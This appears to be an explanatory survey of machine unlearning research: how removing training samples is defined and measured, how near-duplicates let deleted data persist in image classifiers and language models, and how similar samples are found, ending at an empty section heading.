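# Deleting similar samples in machine unlearning: when it completes the removal and when it damages the model

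## What does unlearning a sample mean, and how is success measured?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The main motive is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company that deletes someone's photograph from its servers still runs a model trained on it. Developers also use unlearning for mislabelled records, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who in 2015 envisioned systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly".

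Training data contains similar samples, such as cropped or recompressed copies of a photograph, or reworded versions of a question with much the same answer. A person who wants a photograph removed will usually name only that photograph, so the similar samples stay in the data. Some researchers therefore delete those as well. The larger deletion may complete the removal or may damage the model, and telling which has happened requires a definition of removal and a way to measure it.

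### Training, forgetting and retraining

A training algorithm A adjusts a model's parameters until the model makes few errors on a data set D, producing the original model A(D). Every sample changes the parameters many times, and hardly any parameter matters for only one group of samples. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) scored each weight of their networks for its importance to the data they wanted to delete and to the data they wanted to keep. Only 0.06% of the weights were important only to the data to be deleted, so there was almost nothing they could simply cut out.

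The target samples, T, are the training samples whose influence someone has asked to remove. A similar sample is another training sample that is close to a target under some stated measure. The forget set, F, contains every sample the unlearning procedure is meant to remove. Usually F is just T, but if similar samples are added, F becomes an expanded forget set, T⁺. The retain set, D − F, is the rest of the training set, D.

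The simplest way to unlearn is to discard the model and retrain from scratch, computing A(D − F). This takes a lot of compute, which is why *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its language-model experiments. Approximate unlearning instead modifies the existing model, for instance by training it to give wrong labels on the forget set F and then repairing it on retained data. The procedure, U, takes A(D) and F and, with a fraction of the compute, returns a model that should resemble A(D − F).

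Resemblance needs care, because training is random. Two runs on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of samples, give different models. The formal definition therefore compares distributions over models. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues restate, for every collection Z of possible models,

Pr[A(D − F) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ Z] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned model has exactly the distribution of a retrained one. Small positive values permit small differences.

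### Two standards of success

That definition gives the first standard, the retraining standard, which requires the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a model trained without the target. This is weaker than the word "forgetting" suggests, because a retrained model may still classify the target correctly from what it learned from other samples. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that unlearning only has to remove the additional knowledge the model has because the target was in the training set.

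For a classifier, a quantity from the theorist Vitaly Feldman puts a number on that part. The memorization score of a sample x is

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained on D labels x correctly] − Pr[a model trained on D − {x} labels x correctly].

A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, since no model would predict "chair" for it without training on that picture. An ordinary cat picture among thousands scores close to zero, and unlearning it under the retraining standard requires no change to the model.

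The second standard, the recovery standard, requires that nobody can recover information about the target from the unlearned model. Xu and colleagues adopt this standard, holding that the target should have zero influence on the unlearned model, even through similar samples. Taken literally, the standard cannot be met, because any model that can recognise a beach carries some information about any photograph of a beach. It becomes usable once somebody fixes a recovery method and a threshold, for example that no reconstruction of the image may exceed a given similarity to the original.

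A model can meet the retraining standard and still fail the recovery standard. Let p be a photograph of a woman at a market stall and p′ the same photograph with a strip cropped from one edge. Both are in D. The woman asks the company to delete p, and it retrains from scratch on D − {p}. The new model meets the retraining standard exactly, with ε and δ at zero, because it is the reference model. But p′ was still in the training data. If the network memorizes p′, someone who extracts it recovers the woman, the stall and nearly every pixel of p, so the model fails the recovery standard.

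The memorization score would not have revealed the problem either. With p′ in the data, a model trained without p labels p correctly about as often as a model trained with p, so mem(p) is near zero. Xu and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with handwritten digits. After retraining without a target digit, they could still reconstruct it only when altered versions of it had stayed in the training set. Whether this means that retraining failed, or only that it fulfills a narrower request, is a separate dispute.

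The standards can also differ in the other direction. A company that overwrites all its model's parameters with random numbers fully satisfies the recovery standard but destroys the model. Every evaluation therefore also needs to check what happened to the rest of what the model learned.

### The measures

Accuracy is the most common measure, and unlearning studies report it on three sets of samples. Forget accuracy is the share of samples the unlearned model labels correctly in the forget set, retain accuracy is the share in the retain set, and test accuracy is the share among samples that no version of the model has trained on. If retain or test accuracy falls below that of a retrained model, unlearning has caused collateral damage. An average over tens of thousands of retained images can hide harm to the few that most resemble the deleted ones, so some studies score those separately as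 a retain-similar set.

A model can forget images and still label most of them correctly, so high accuracy on the forgotten images, called forget accuracy, does not by itself mean that unlearning failed. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then chose 5,000 of them at random as the forget set. The original model labelled all 5,000 correctly. A model retrained on only the other 35,000 images still labelled 86.32% of the forget set correctly, close to its test accuracy of 85.91%, because it had been trained on neither the forget set nor the test images.

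An approximate method that drove forget accuracy to zero on this forget set would therefore have to misclassify more than 4,300 images that a model never trained on them classifies correctly. This over-forgetting may damage features that other images need, and it also leaks information about what was deleted. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues point out that such a large departure from the retrained model is detectable, and an observer who finds a network unusually bad at classifying certain ordinary photographs of ships can guess that somebody had them deleted.

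In one common experiment, the deletion of a whole class, the right forget accuracy is zero, because a classifier that never trained on airplanes has not learned to output the label "airplane". Vahedifar and colleagues retrained networks after three types of deletion on CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and RTI, a set of touch and motion recordings from twenty people operating a robot at a distance. The forget accuracies of their retrained ResNet-18 networks, a standard design with 18 layers, were as follows.

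| Data set | Whole class deleted | Subclass deleted | Individual samples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 26.6% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 24.0% | 69.6% |
| RTI | 0% | 86.7% | 81.0% |

The correct forget accuracy therefore ranges from 0% to 92%, depending on the type of deletion and the data. A reported forget accuracy means little without the retrained model's figure for comparison. The assumption that lower is better comes from class deletion, where it happens to hold.

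Accuracy also measures only whether the top label is correct. A model may give the right class with 99% confidence or with 51%, and the extra confidence can be a sign that it memorized the sample. Some studies therefore compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full output probabilities of the unlearned and retrained models, averaged over the forget set. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

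A membership inference attack uses this kind of difference to guess whether a sample was in the training data. For unlearning, as *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes it, the attacker tries to distinguish forgotten samples from samples the model was never trained on by comparing the model's behaviour on them, such as its loss. The defender succeeds if the attacker does no better than random guessing. The attacker should not do reliably worse either, since someone who is wrong 80% of the time could reverse their answers and be right 80% of the time. For this reason, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns against treating every drop in the attack's success as progress.

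Simple attacks apply one rule to all samples, and an average score at chance level can hide individual samples that remain identifiable. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compares such an attack with U-LiRA, which evaluates each sample separately and almost always does better. Vahedifar and colleagues ran U-LiRA with 16 auxiliary networks, called shadow models. Each forgotten sample was in the training data of exactly eight of them, and all 16 then underwent the same unlearning procedure. For each sample, the attacker checks whether the confidence of the model under attack better fits the range from networks that had trained on the sample or the range from those that had not. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation from a retrained model. A second measure is the share of true members that the attacker identifies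 while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members.

On individual images from CIFAR-100, this attack and forget accuracy ranked two methods in opposite order. A retrained network scored 69.5% on the forget set. SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, came within about five points of that score, but the attack still reached an AUC of 89.45 against it. Vahedifar and colleagues' own method scored 26 points above the retrained network, but the attack's AUC was only 55.1. A method can match the retrained network's average accuracy and still differ greatly from it on individual images.

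Membership inference relates to the retraining standard. For the recovery standard, Xu and colleagues used more direct tests. With images, they used a technique that reconstructs training pictures from a model's parameters. They ran it on the original model, kept the recovered picture closest to the target, and ran it again after unlearning. They compared both recovered pictures with the target using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which approaches 1 as two images become more alike in brightness, contrast and structure. If the value is high before unlearning and low afterward, the picture is gone; if it is high both times, the picture can still be recovered, whatever the source.

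For text, they asked the language model the question from a target question-and-answer pair and scored its reply with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of a reply overlaps with that of a reference answer. They scored the model before and after unlearning, and for similar samples they also compared the results with its score before it had trained on the data. This baseline matters because a general language model's reply will share some words with almost any sensible answer. A reply can also reveal the whole content of the deleted answer in other words and still get a low ROUGE score. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that two common unlearning methods stopped a model from producing the target text, but the model still generated paraphrases containing the same unwanted knowledge.

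### Clean outputs, unchanged interiors

Most of these measures examine a model's outputs. A neural network first turns its input into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into an answer. An unlearning method can change the last layer and leave the earlier layers as they were. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar distinction between two aims, removing the data's influence from the parameters and suppressing information in the outputs.

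In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) deleted one class from CIFAR-10 with seven approximate methods. They compared the results with ten models retrained under different random seeds, so that ordinary variation between training runs would not be mistaken for a trace of the deleted class. Five methods reached a forget accuracy of exactly 0%, and a sixth reached 0.02%. The researchers then froze each network's internal layers and trained a linear probe, a single new layer that learns from labelled data to predict the classes from the network's internal representation. The probe identified 45% of the deleted class on a retrained model, compared with 70% to 83% on four of the methods whose forget accuracy was at or near 0%.

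A fifth method, SCRUB, appeared to pass the probe at 46%, but its representations of the deleted class were less similar to the retrained models' than the original model's were. Every method failed at least part of this comparison of internal geometry. A short proof shows why outputs alone cannot establish that representations match. If the last layer multiplies the representation by a matrix W, and Wz = 0 for some non-zero vector z, then adding z to the representation of every forgotten sample leaves all outputs unchanged.

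A deleted class that the probe could still detect was not always easy to relearn. Yong and colleagues gave the models five images of the deleted class and counted how many passes of further training restored 90% accuracy on it. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. Models unlearned with a method called SSD needed only 25 to 35. Another method, Amnesiac, never reached 90% within the time allowed, although the probe had identified the deleted class from the model's internals three times out of four.

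In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning methods to only the last layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Several methods still scored 0% on the forgotten class with little loss elsewhere. But a probe also recovered 77% of the class from a model retrained without it, because features learned from nine classes of photographs are largely enough to identify a tenth. A probe result should therefore be compared with a retrained model from the same study. Figures can differ between studies even with the same network design and image collection, as do the 77% here and the 45% from Yong and colleagues.

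*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 image unlearning methods and also finds that most leave the deleted information in the intermediate layers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a language model can stop producing information about a subject while its hidden states still encode it. Yong and Gao's experiments cover whole classes, so they do not show how much information about a single photograph would remain in a model's internal layers.

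### Which retrained model to compare with

Nearly every measure above uses a retrained model as its reference. When a procedure removes the targets together with their similar samples, that reference can be either A(D − T), a model retrained with only the targets removed, or A(D − T⁺), a model retrained with the whole expanded forget set removed.

In the market photograph example, suppose that 95 of 100 models trained without p but with p′ label p correctly, compared with 60 of 100 trained without either. A company unlearns both pictures, and its model behaves like the second group. The model matches A(D − T⁺), so the procedure carried out the deletion the company chose. But compared with A(D − T), the model has over-forgotten by 35 percentage points, which is how far it has moved beyond what the woman's own request required.

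The retain set also depends on which reference is used. Under A(D − T), the cropped copy is retained data and a loss of accuracy on it counts as damage, whereas under A(D − T⁺) the same loss is intended. Two studies can therefore report different retain accuracies for the same model because one excludes the most affected samples from the retain set.

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for matching a model retrained without the listed samples, and "unlearning" for matching one that never trained on any sample of the same concept or behaviour. The two coincide when the list contains every such sample. An expanded forget set usually lies somewhere between, since a similarity search may miss some related samples and include some unrelated ones. The retrained model A(D − T⁺) would then still learn from the related samples that were missed and lose the unrelated ones that were removed.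 A membership attack on the listed samples can fail even when the same attack succeeds on unlisted samples of the concept, so it would not reveal what the search missed.

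## Can a deleted sample survive through copies left in the data?

A model can retain the content of a deleted sample through copies left in the training data, even after retraining from scratch. Researchers have shown this for image classifiers and language models, though the effect is much weaker in some experiments than in others. They disagree about whether it counts as a failure of unlearning.

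### Copies in standard image collections

Copies are common even in data that researchers have cleaned. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used a small network to find the training image closest to each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found that 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Most were near-duplicates, meaning the same camera shot with different colours, position or scale. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical images would have missed all 286.

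The true numbers are probably higher. According to *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022), many near-duplicates remain in the cleaned version of CIFAR-10 that Barz and Denzler released, possibly because they checked only one neighbour per image. Other collections also contain near-duplicates. The cleaning described in *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

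These counts cover pairs split between the training and test sets. Unlearning involves pairs within the training set, which Barz and Denzler did not search. But if the split was random, a training image is about as likely as a test image to have a copy in the training data, which would mean roughly 1,400 such training images in CIFAR-10 and 4,500 in CIFAR-100.

A test image with a near-duplicate in the training set is like a deleted image whose copy stayed in the data, because the network trained on the copy but not on the image itself. Barz and Denzler found that ResNet-110, a deep image classifier, misclassified none of these test images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. The duplicated images may be easier than average, but that alone is unlikely to explain an error rate that is nine times lower on CIFAR-100.

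### A deletion request used as an attack

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, studied an attacker who exploits copies on purpose. The attacker gets copies of some training images into the same training set and later asks the model's owner to delete the copies. The originals stay in the training set, and the attacker then shows that the model still recognises the deleted images and accuses the owner of ignoring the request.

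The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and usually deleted 600 images. Besides retraining, they included two approximate methods. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, scaled by an estimate of how much each weight matters to the deleted data. Relabelling trains the model on the deleted images with random wrong labels.

Ye and colleagues checked each deletion with a trigger, a mark on the images that teaches the model to output a chosen label. Once the marked images are gone, the mark should no longer produce that label. The results below are for a small network on CIFAR-10. The two approximate methods had to unlearn near-duplicates that they had altered to escape de-duplication, the automatic removal of copies.

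| | Test accuracy | Trigger works on deleted copies | Trigger works on retained originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 68.62% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Retraining | 69.65% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| Fisher forgetting | 69.01% | 99.78% | 100% |
| Relabelling | 11.34% | 9.34% | 99.98% |

Retraining failed this check almost completely, as the test's design guaranteed. Ye and colleagues had put the same trigger on the originals, and the retrained network learned it from them. The 99.96% therefore shows that a network can learn a trigger from the images that carry it, but not how much of a photograph's own content survives.

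Accuracy on the deleted images is more informative, but the results are mixed. After retraining, the small network labelled 72.2% of the 600 deleted images correctly, compared with 67.8% of the test images. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the originals left in the data. But when they deleted 2,000 images, the retrained network scored 67.8% on the deleted images and 68.0% on the test set, although it still labelled 89.5% of the originals correctly. A ResNet retrained after 600 deletions scored 87.2% on the deleted images and 80.7% on the test set.

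Ye and colleagues' test of de-duplication isolates the effect of copies better. The owner looked for copies by comparing image features from a publicly available network, and deleted the originals it matched along with the requested images. This search easily caught identical copies but only about half of the altered ones. A network retrained after the search scored 75.9% on the deleted images, 7.1 points above its test accuracy. When the owner had a perfect list of copies instead, the score was 69.5%, only 1.8 points above test accuracy. The altered copies that the search missed were therefore enough to raise accuracy on the deleted images. Better detection did not help Fisher forgetting, which left accuracy on the deleted images at 83.9% in both cases, almost the same as before unlearning.

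### Damage from unlearning one copy

Relabelling disabled the trigger on the deleted images but severely damaged the model. Test accuracy fell to about 11% on CIFAR-10, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and from 87% to 9% on SVHN. Ye and colleagues attribute the damage to the copies, but they never applied relabelling to a training set without copies, so the method itself may have caused it. In the runs where the owner also deleted the matched originals, a repair step of further training on the retained data brought test accuracy back up to 65.6%, compared with 69.1% before unlearning.

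With identical copies, relabelling left the trigger working on 79.3% of the originals but only 1.14% of the copies. These figures do not fit the set-up, because a network should give identical images the same label.

The damage is easier to attribute in their experiments with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They trained agents in several grid worlds, one of them an exact or near copy of another, and then made the agents unlearn the copy. With an exact copy, the average reward in the original world fell from 53.6 to about 42 under both approximate methods. The average over all the remaining worlds fell only from 53.9 to about 52.7, so someone looking only at that average would have missed most of the loss. With a near copy, the reward in the original world fell less, to between 47 and 49.

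After retraining, the agent still earned a reward of 52.1 in the deleted world, mostly because of what it had learned from the other worlds. When Ye and colleagues removed the original world as well, the reward fell only to 50.7, so the copy had made little difference.

They also tested federated learning, in which many clients jointly train a shared model by sending updates to a server. The attacker copied the shared model instead of training samples, sent the copies back as its own updates, and then asked the server to unlearn them. The server used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on the data to be forgotten. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy fell from 98.2% to 18.5%. De-duplication detected exact copies, so the server could refuse the request, but it missed altered copies, and unlearning those left accuracy at 43.1%. Retraining without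 the attacker kept accuracy at 97.8%.

### Text that a retrained model still completes

Researchers can test deletion more directly in language models, by checking whether a model reproduces a deleted text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did so for 151,598 documents.

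They then removed these 50-token sequences from the training data, using filters of different strength, and trained new models on the rest. The weakest filter deleted only exact occurrences of the whole sequence, and the strongest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. After exact filtering, the retrained models still completed up to 40% of the removed sequences word for word, compared with about 1% after the five-token filter.

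Liu and colleagues searched the original data for texts close to a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the survivors were templates. Given the start of a genealogy page about the Irish McSweeney family, the model correctly continued with questions about the family's crest and coat of arms. It also completed a page about the English Ragsdale family that used the same template. The only details specific to either family, its name and origin, were already in the prompt, so these completions reveal nothing private. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, also found that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a private message or an original paragraph would survive deletion.

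The sequences that survived the five-token filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorized them. However, the five-token filter kept only about 69% of the training tokens, compared with 99.95% for exact filtering, because five-token matches also catch ordinary phrases in unrelated documents.

### How much an altered copy counts

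Liu and colleagues' filters classify each text as a copy or not a copy. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a partly altered copy, or "fuzzy duplicate", adds to memorization. They wrote artificial texts of 100 tokens, inserted each one into a book together with nine altered versions, and trained existing language models further on the books. They measured memorization by how well a membership inference attack could pick out the inserted texts.

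To measure how much the altered copies contribute, they repeated the training with exact copies and counted how many were needed for the attack to work equally well. If nine altered copies help the attack as much as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as about 0.67 of an exact copy. The first two rows below give the range across four models, and the other rows are for GPT-Neo 1.3B only.

| Change to the 100-token text | Value of one altered copy (exact copy = 1) |
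|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.13–0.19 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| A random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| Order of 10% of token pairs reversed | 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Shared wording contributed more to memorization than shared meaning. Copies with 15 randomly replaced tokens had a larger effect than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements badly distort the text and the paraphrases kept its meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might depend more on meaning. Their attack also measures only memorization of the exact wording. A model may still learn a diagnosis from a paraphrased medical record, even if the paraphrase does little to help it reproduce the original.

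The experiment has an important limit for unlearning because the original text was always in the training data along with its altered copies. It shows how much the copies strengthen memory of an original that is present, but not how much they would preserve if someone deleted the original. *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, has the same limit. Its attack scored an AUC of 0.90 after ten exact copies, 0.87 when the copies differed from the original in four tokens, and 0.59 when the model had seen the original only once.

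Fuzzy duplicates are widespread in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and searched a twentieth of the data for altered versions. Scaled to the full dataset, the results suggest that each sequence has about 4,000 fuzzy duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ only in the name and a few facts. Another common cleaning step, deleting repeated stretches of 50 or more tokens, would still leave about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates within 20 edits of each sequence. The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated text and do not expect a random sentence to have many fuzzy duplicates.

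### Can retraining fail?

One side of the dispute holds that retraining cannot fail, because it meets the retraining standard by definition. Ye and colleagues cite Anvith Thudi and colleagues, who argue that unlearning should be defined only at the level of the algorithms used. Work on "forging", which Liu and colleagues discuss, gives a reason for this view. A training step on one batch of data can change a model in exactly the same way as a step on another batch, so no one can prove from the finished model alone which samples it was trained on.

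Ye and colleagues' own trigger test supports this view. The trigger worked on 99.98% of the copies before unlearning and on 99.96% after an honest retraining. The test could not distinguish an owner who retrained from one who ignored the request, and the attacker's accusation against the owner who retrained would be false. Behavioural tests like this can expose a dishonest owner only if somebody has ruled out copies.

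The argument is weaker when applied to influence. In the example of the market photograph p and its cropped copy p′, 95 of 100 models label p correctly after training on either picture or both, and 60 do after training on neither. Removing only one picture changes nothing, so each has zero influence on its own, but removing both reduces the number of correct models by 35. Measuring one sample at a time attributes this joint influence to neither picture. Nothing depended on p alone, so retraining without p leaves everything the model learned from the two pictures together.

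The other side argues from the purpose of deletion. Ye and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation as requiring owners to eliminate any influence of the withdrawn data, and Xu and colleagues extend this to influence through similar samples. What the law covers is a separate question. But the original aim of unlearning was also broader than removing a single record, since Cao and Yang's 2015 proposal included the "lineages" of the deleted data, meaning whatever was derived from it.

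The argument applies only to samples derived from p. If someone made p′ by cropping p, then p′ would not exist without p, and there is a good case that a request to delete p should cover both. A nearly identical photograph of the stall taken by another visitor does not derive from p. The woman may still want it deleted because of what it reveals about her, but its influence on the model is not part of p's influence.

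By this test, Ye and colleagues' attack is not a case of incomplete removal. Their attacker asks the owner to delete the copies. The originals remain, but they came first and belong to the victim. To satisfy the attacker, the owner would have to delete the victim's images as well.

Liu and colleagues accept retraining as the standard for unlearning, but warn that it does not guarantee output suppression (preventing a model from producing a particular text), and their experiment supports this warning. To keep a passage from ever appearing, a publisher would also need its near-duplicates removed or the model's output filtered. Shilov and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning will have to work on groups of related samples, which a list of exact records does not identify.

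## How are the similar samples found?

A person who asks for a deletion names one photograph or document, so somebody else has to search the training set for similar samples. The search needs a way to rank every other training sample by its similarity to the target, and a rule for choosing the cutoff.

Measures of resemblance compare samples by their pixels, their words or the features a network extracts from them. Measures of effect estimate how differently the model would treat the target if a candidate had been missing from training. The two can disagree. Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a sentence from a Harry Potter book about making telephone calls and shouting. A model that was never trained on Harry Potter could still complete this sentence, because similar ones might appear in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* or in a legal case. A search for texts that resemble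 the whole book would find neither source.

### Pixels and structure

The simplest measure for images is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values,

d(x, y) = √Σⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ)²,

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the values of pixel j in the two images. The formula treats every pixel separately, and this can mislead. Brighten every pixel of a photograph by 30 levels out of 255, and the result is exactly as far from the original as a version with random noise of plus or minus 30 at each pixel. People would call the brightened version the same picture.

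SSIM, which Xu and colleagues also use to judge reconstructed images, compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one pair of windows,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)],

where μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the windows, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Uniform brightening changes only the means, so the score stays high. But SSIM still compares the same positions in both images. If a shirt has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting the picture by one pixel puts black where white was. The covariance turns negative and the score falls from 1 to almost −1. Cropping and rotation cause milder versions of the same problem.

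Xu and colleagues use SSIM to choose which images to delete along with a target. In their handwritten-digit data, however, most of the similar samples they had planted had a pixel-level cosine similarity to the target below 0.8, although they formed one cluster in a ResNet-50 network's feature space. A strict SSIM threshold could therefore miss some of the samples the method is meant to catch.

### Embeddings

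An embedding φ(x) is a network's internal representation of x, treated as a vector. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings:

cos(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(y)‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues used it to build their retain-similar set. They passed the 40,000 training images through the original network once, turning each into a vector of 512 numbers. For each image in the forget set, they then picked the closest retained image of the same class.

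A classifier's embeddings mostly preserve what the classifier needs to tell its classes apart. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found that ten directions account for 90% of the variation in their network's embeddings of the training images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Two unrelated photographs of ships can therefore lie almost as close together as two crops of one photograph. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also show that Euclidean distance did not reflect which class a CIFAR-10 training image belonged to. A lookalike with a different label can push the model away from the target's label, and restricting the search to the target's class excludes such lookalikes.

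### Overlapping text

For text, the usual measure is the overlap between two sets of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters or words. If A and B are the n-gram sets of two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair of documents in a web-scale collection would take far too long, so developers first find likely pairs with a method called MinHash. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical set-up:

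1. Split each document into runs of five characters.
2. Apply 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and keep the smallest number from each function. Two documents share any given minimum with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity.
3. Divide the 112 minima into 14 bands of eight. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one band.
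4. Estimate the similarity of each candidate pair from its minima, and accept the pair if the estimate exceeds 0.8.

With r bands of b numbers each, a pair with similarity s becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ, a formula also given in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). In the set-up above, the probability is about 5% for documents with similarity 0.5 and 92% for documents with similarity 0.8. *MegaMath* (2025) uses 11 bands of ten numbers with a target threshold of 0.75, which gives a pair exactly at that threshold only a 47% chance of becoming a candidate. One missed copy can make a deletion fail, whereas missing a few pairs hardly matters when cleaning a web crawl.

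N-gram overlap also drops quickly when someone edits a text. A passage of 100 words contains 96 runs of five words. If someone replaces ten words spread evenly through it, each replacement breaks five runs, so 46 survive and the Jaccard similarity is 46/146, or 0.32. A threshold of 0.8 would leave such a copy in the data, although Shilov and colleagues found that copies altered about this much still add considerably to memorization. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists paraphrases, translations, and short questions inside much longer documents as other matches that can score low.

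### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training sample without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics. Suppose a training sample z gets slightly more weight than the other n − 1. The parameters then move in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian represents the resistance of the rest of the data: parameters move little in directions where that would raise the loss on many other samples. Removing z amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the loss on a target t changes by approximately

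(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A large positive value means the model would do worse on the target without z. The value can be negative even for a sample with the same label as the target. Koh and Liang found a handwritten 7 in the training data that made their model less likely to recognise another 7. Comparing the pixels did not reveal this effect.

The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is not true of deep networks. It also fails when the model is very confident, because the loss is then nearly flat and its gradient nearly zero. Yeh and colleagues computed influence scores for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and for more than 300 of them every training image scored exactly zero. This is a problem for unlearning because a model is usually confident about the samples it was trained on.

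### Representer points

Yeh and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure that uses only the last layer. They refit that layer with a penalty, of strength λ, on the size of its weights. At the end of this training, the network's output for a target t, before its conversion into probabilities, is exactly a sum over the training samples:

Φ(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)·f(t), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂L/∂Φ(xᵢ).

Here f(x) is the input to the last layer. Each term is the similarity between a training sample and the target, multiplied by a weight αᵢ that reflects how much error the model still makes on that sample. The samples with the largest terms are the representer points.

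A near-perfect copy of the target can score low if the model already fits it well, since αᵢ is then close to zero. Another weakness, noted in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), is that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the whole model. Representer points therefore cannot detect a sample that mattered mainly by shaping earlier layers.

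### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues measured effects by actually retraining. They trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images, and recorded every network's margin on each image, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. For each target they then fitted a linear formula, the datamodel, that predicts the margin after training on any subset S′:

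g(S′) = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ · 1[xᵢ ∈ S′],

where 1[xᵢ ∈ S′] is 1 if image i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The weight θᵢ estimates how much image i helps the network classify the target. When the target is itself a training image, as in unlearning, the fit uses only networks that trained without it.

The images with the largest weights usually look like the target, even though the formula never uses their content. Ilyas and colleagues showed people each CIFAR-10 test image with its ten highest-weighted training images. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators said at least one training image came from the same scene. That is more than three times as many as Barz and Denzler found with embeddings, though "same scene" is a looser criterion than theirs. On satellite photographs, where coordinates identify images of the same place, datamodels consistently found more matches than embedding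 distance.

The size of the random subsets affects which similar samples a datamodel finds. In one case, a datamodel fitted on random tenths of the data found a group of near-duplicates that the one fitted on random halves missed. A likely reason is that near-duplicates are redundant. If a target has five near-duplicates and any one of them is as useful as all five, each one matters only in subsets that lack the other four. About 6% of random halves lack those four, compared with 66% of random tenths.

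### Three candidates, three rankings

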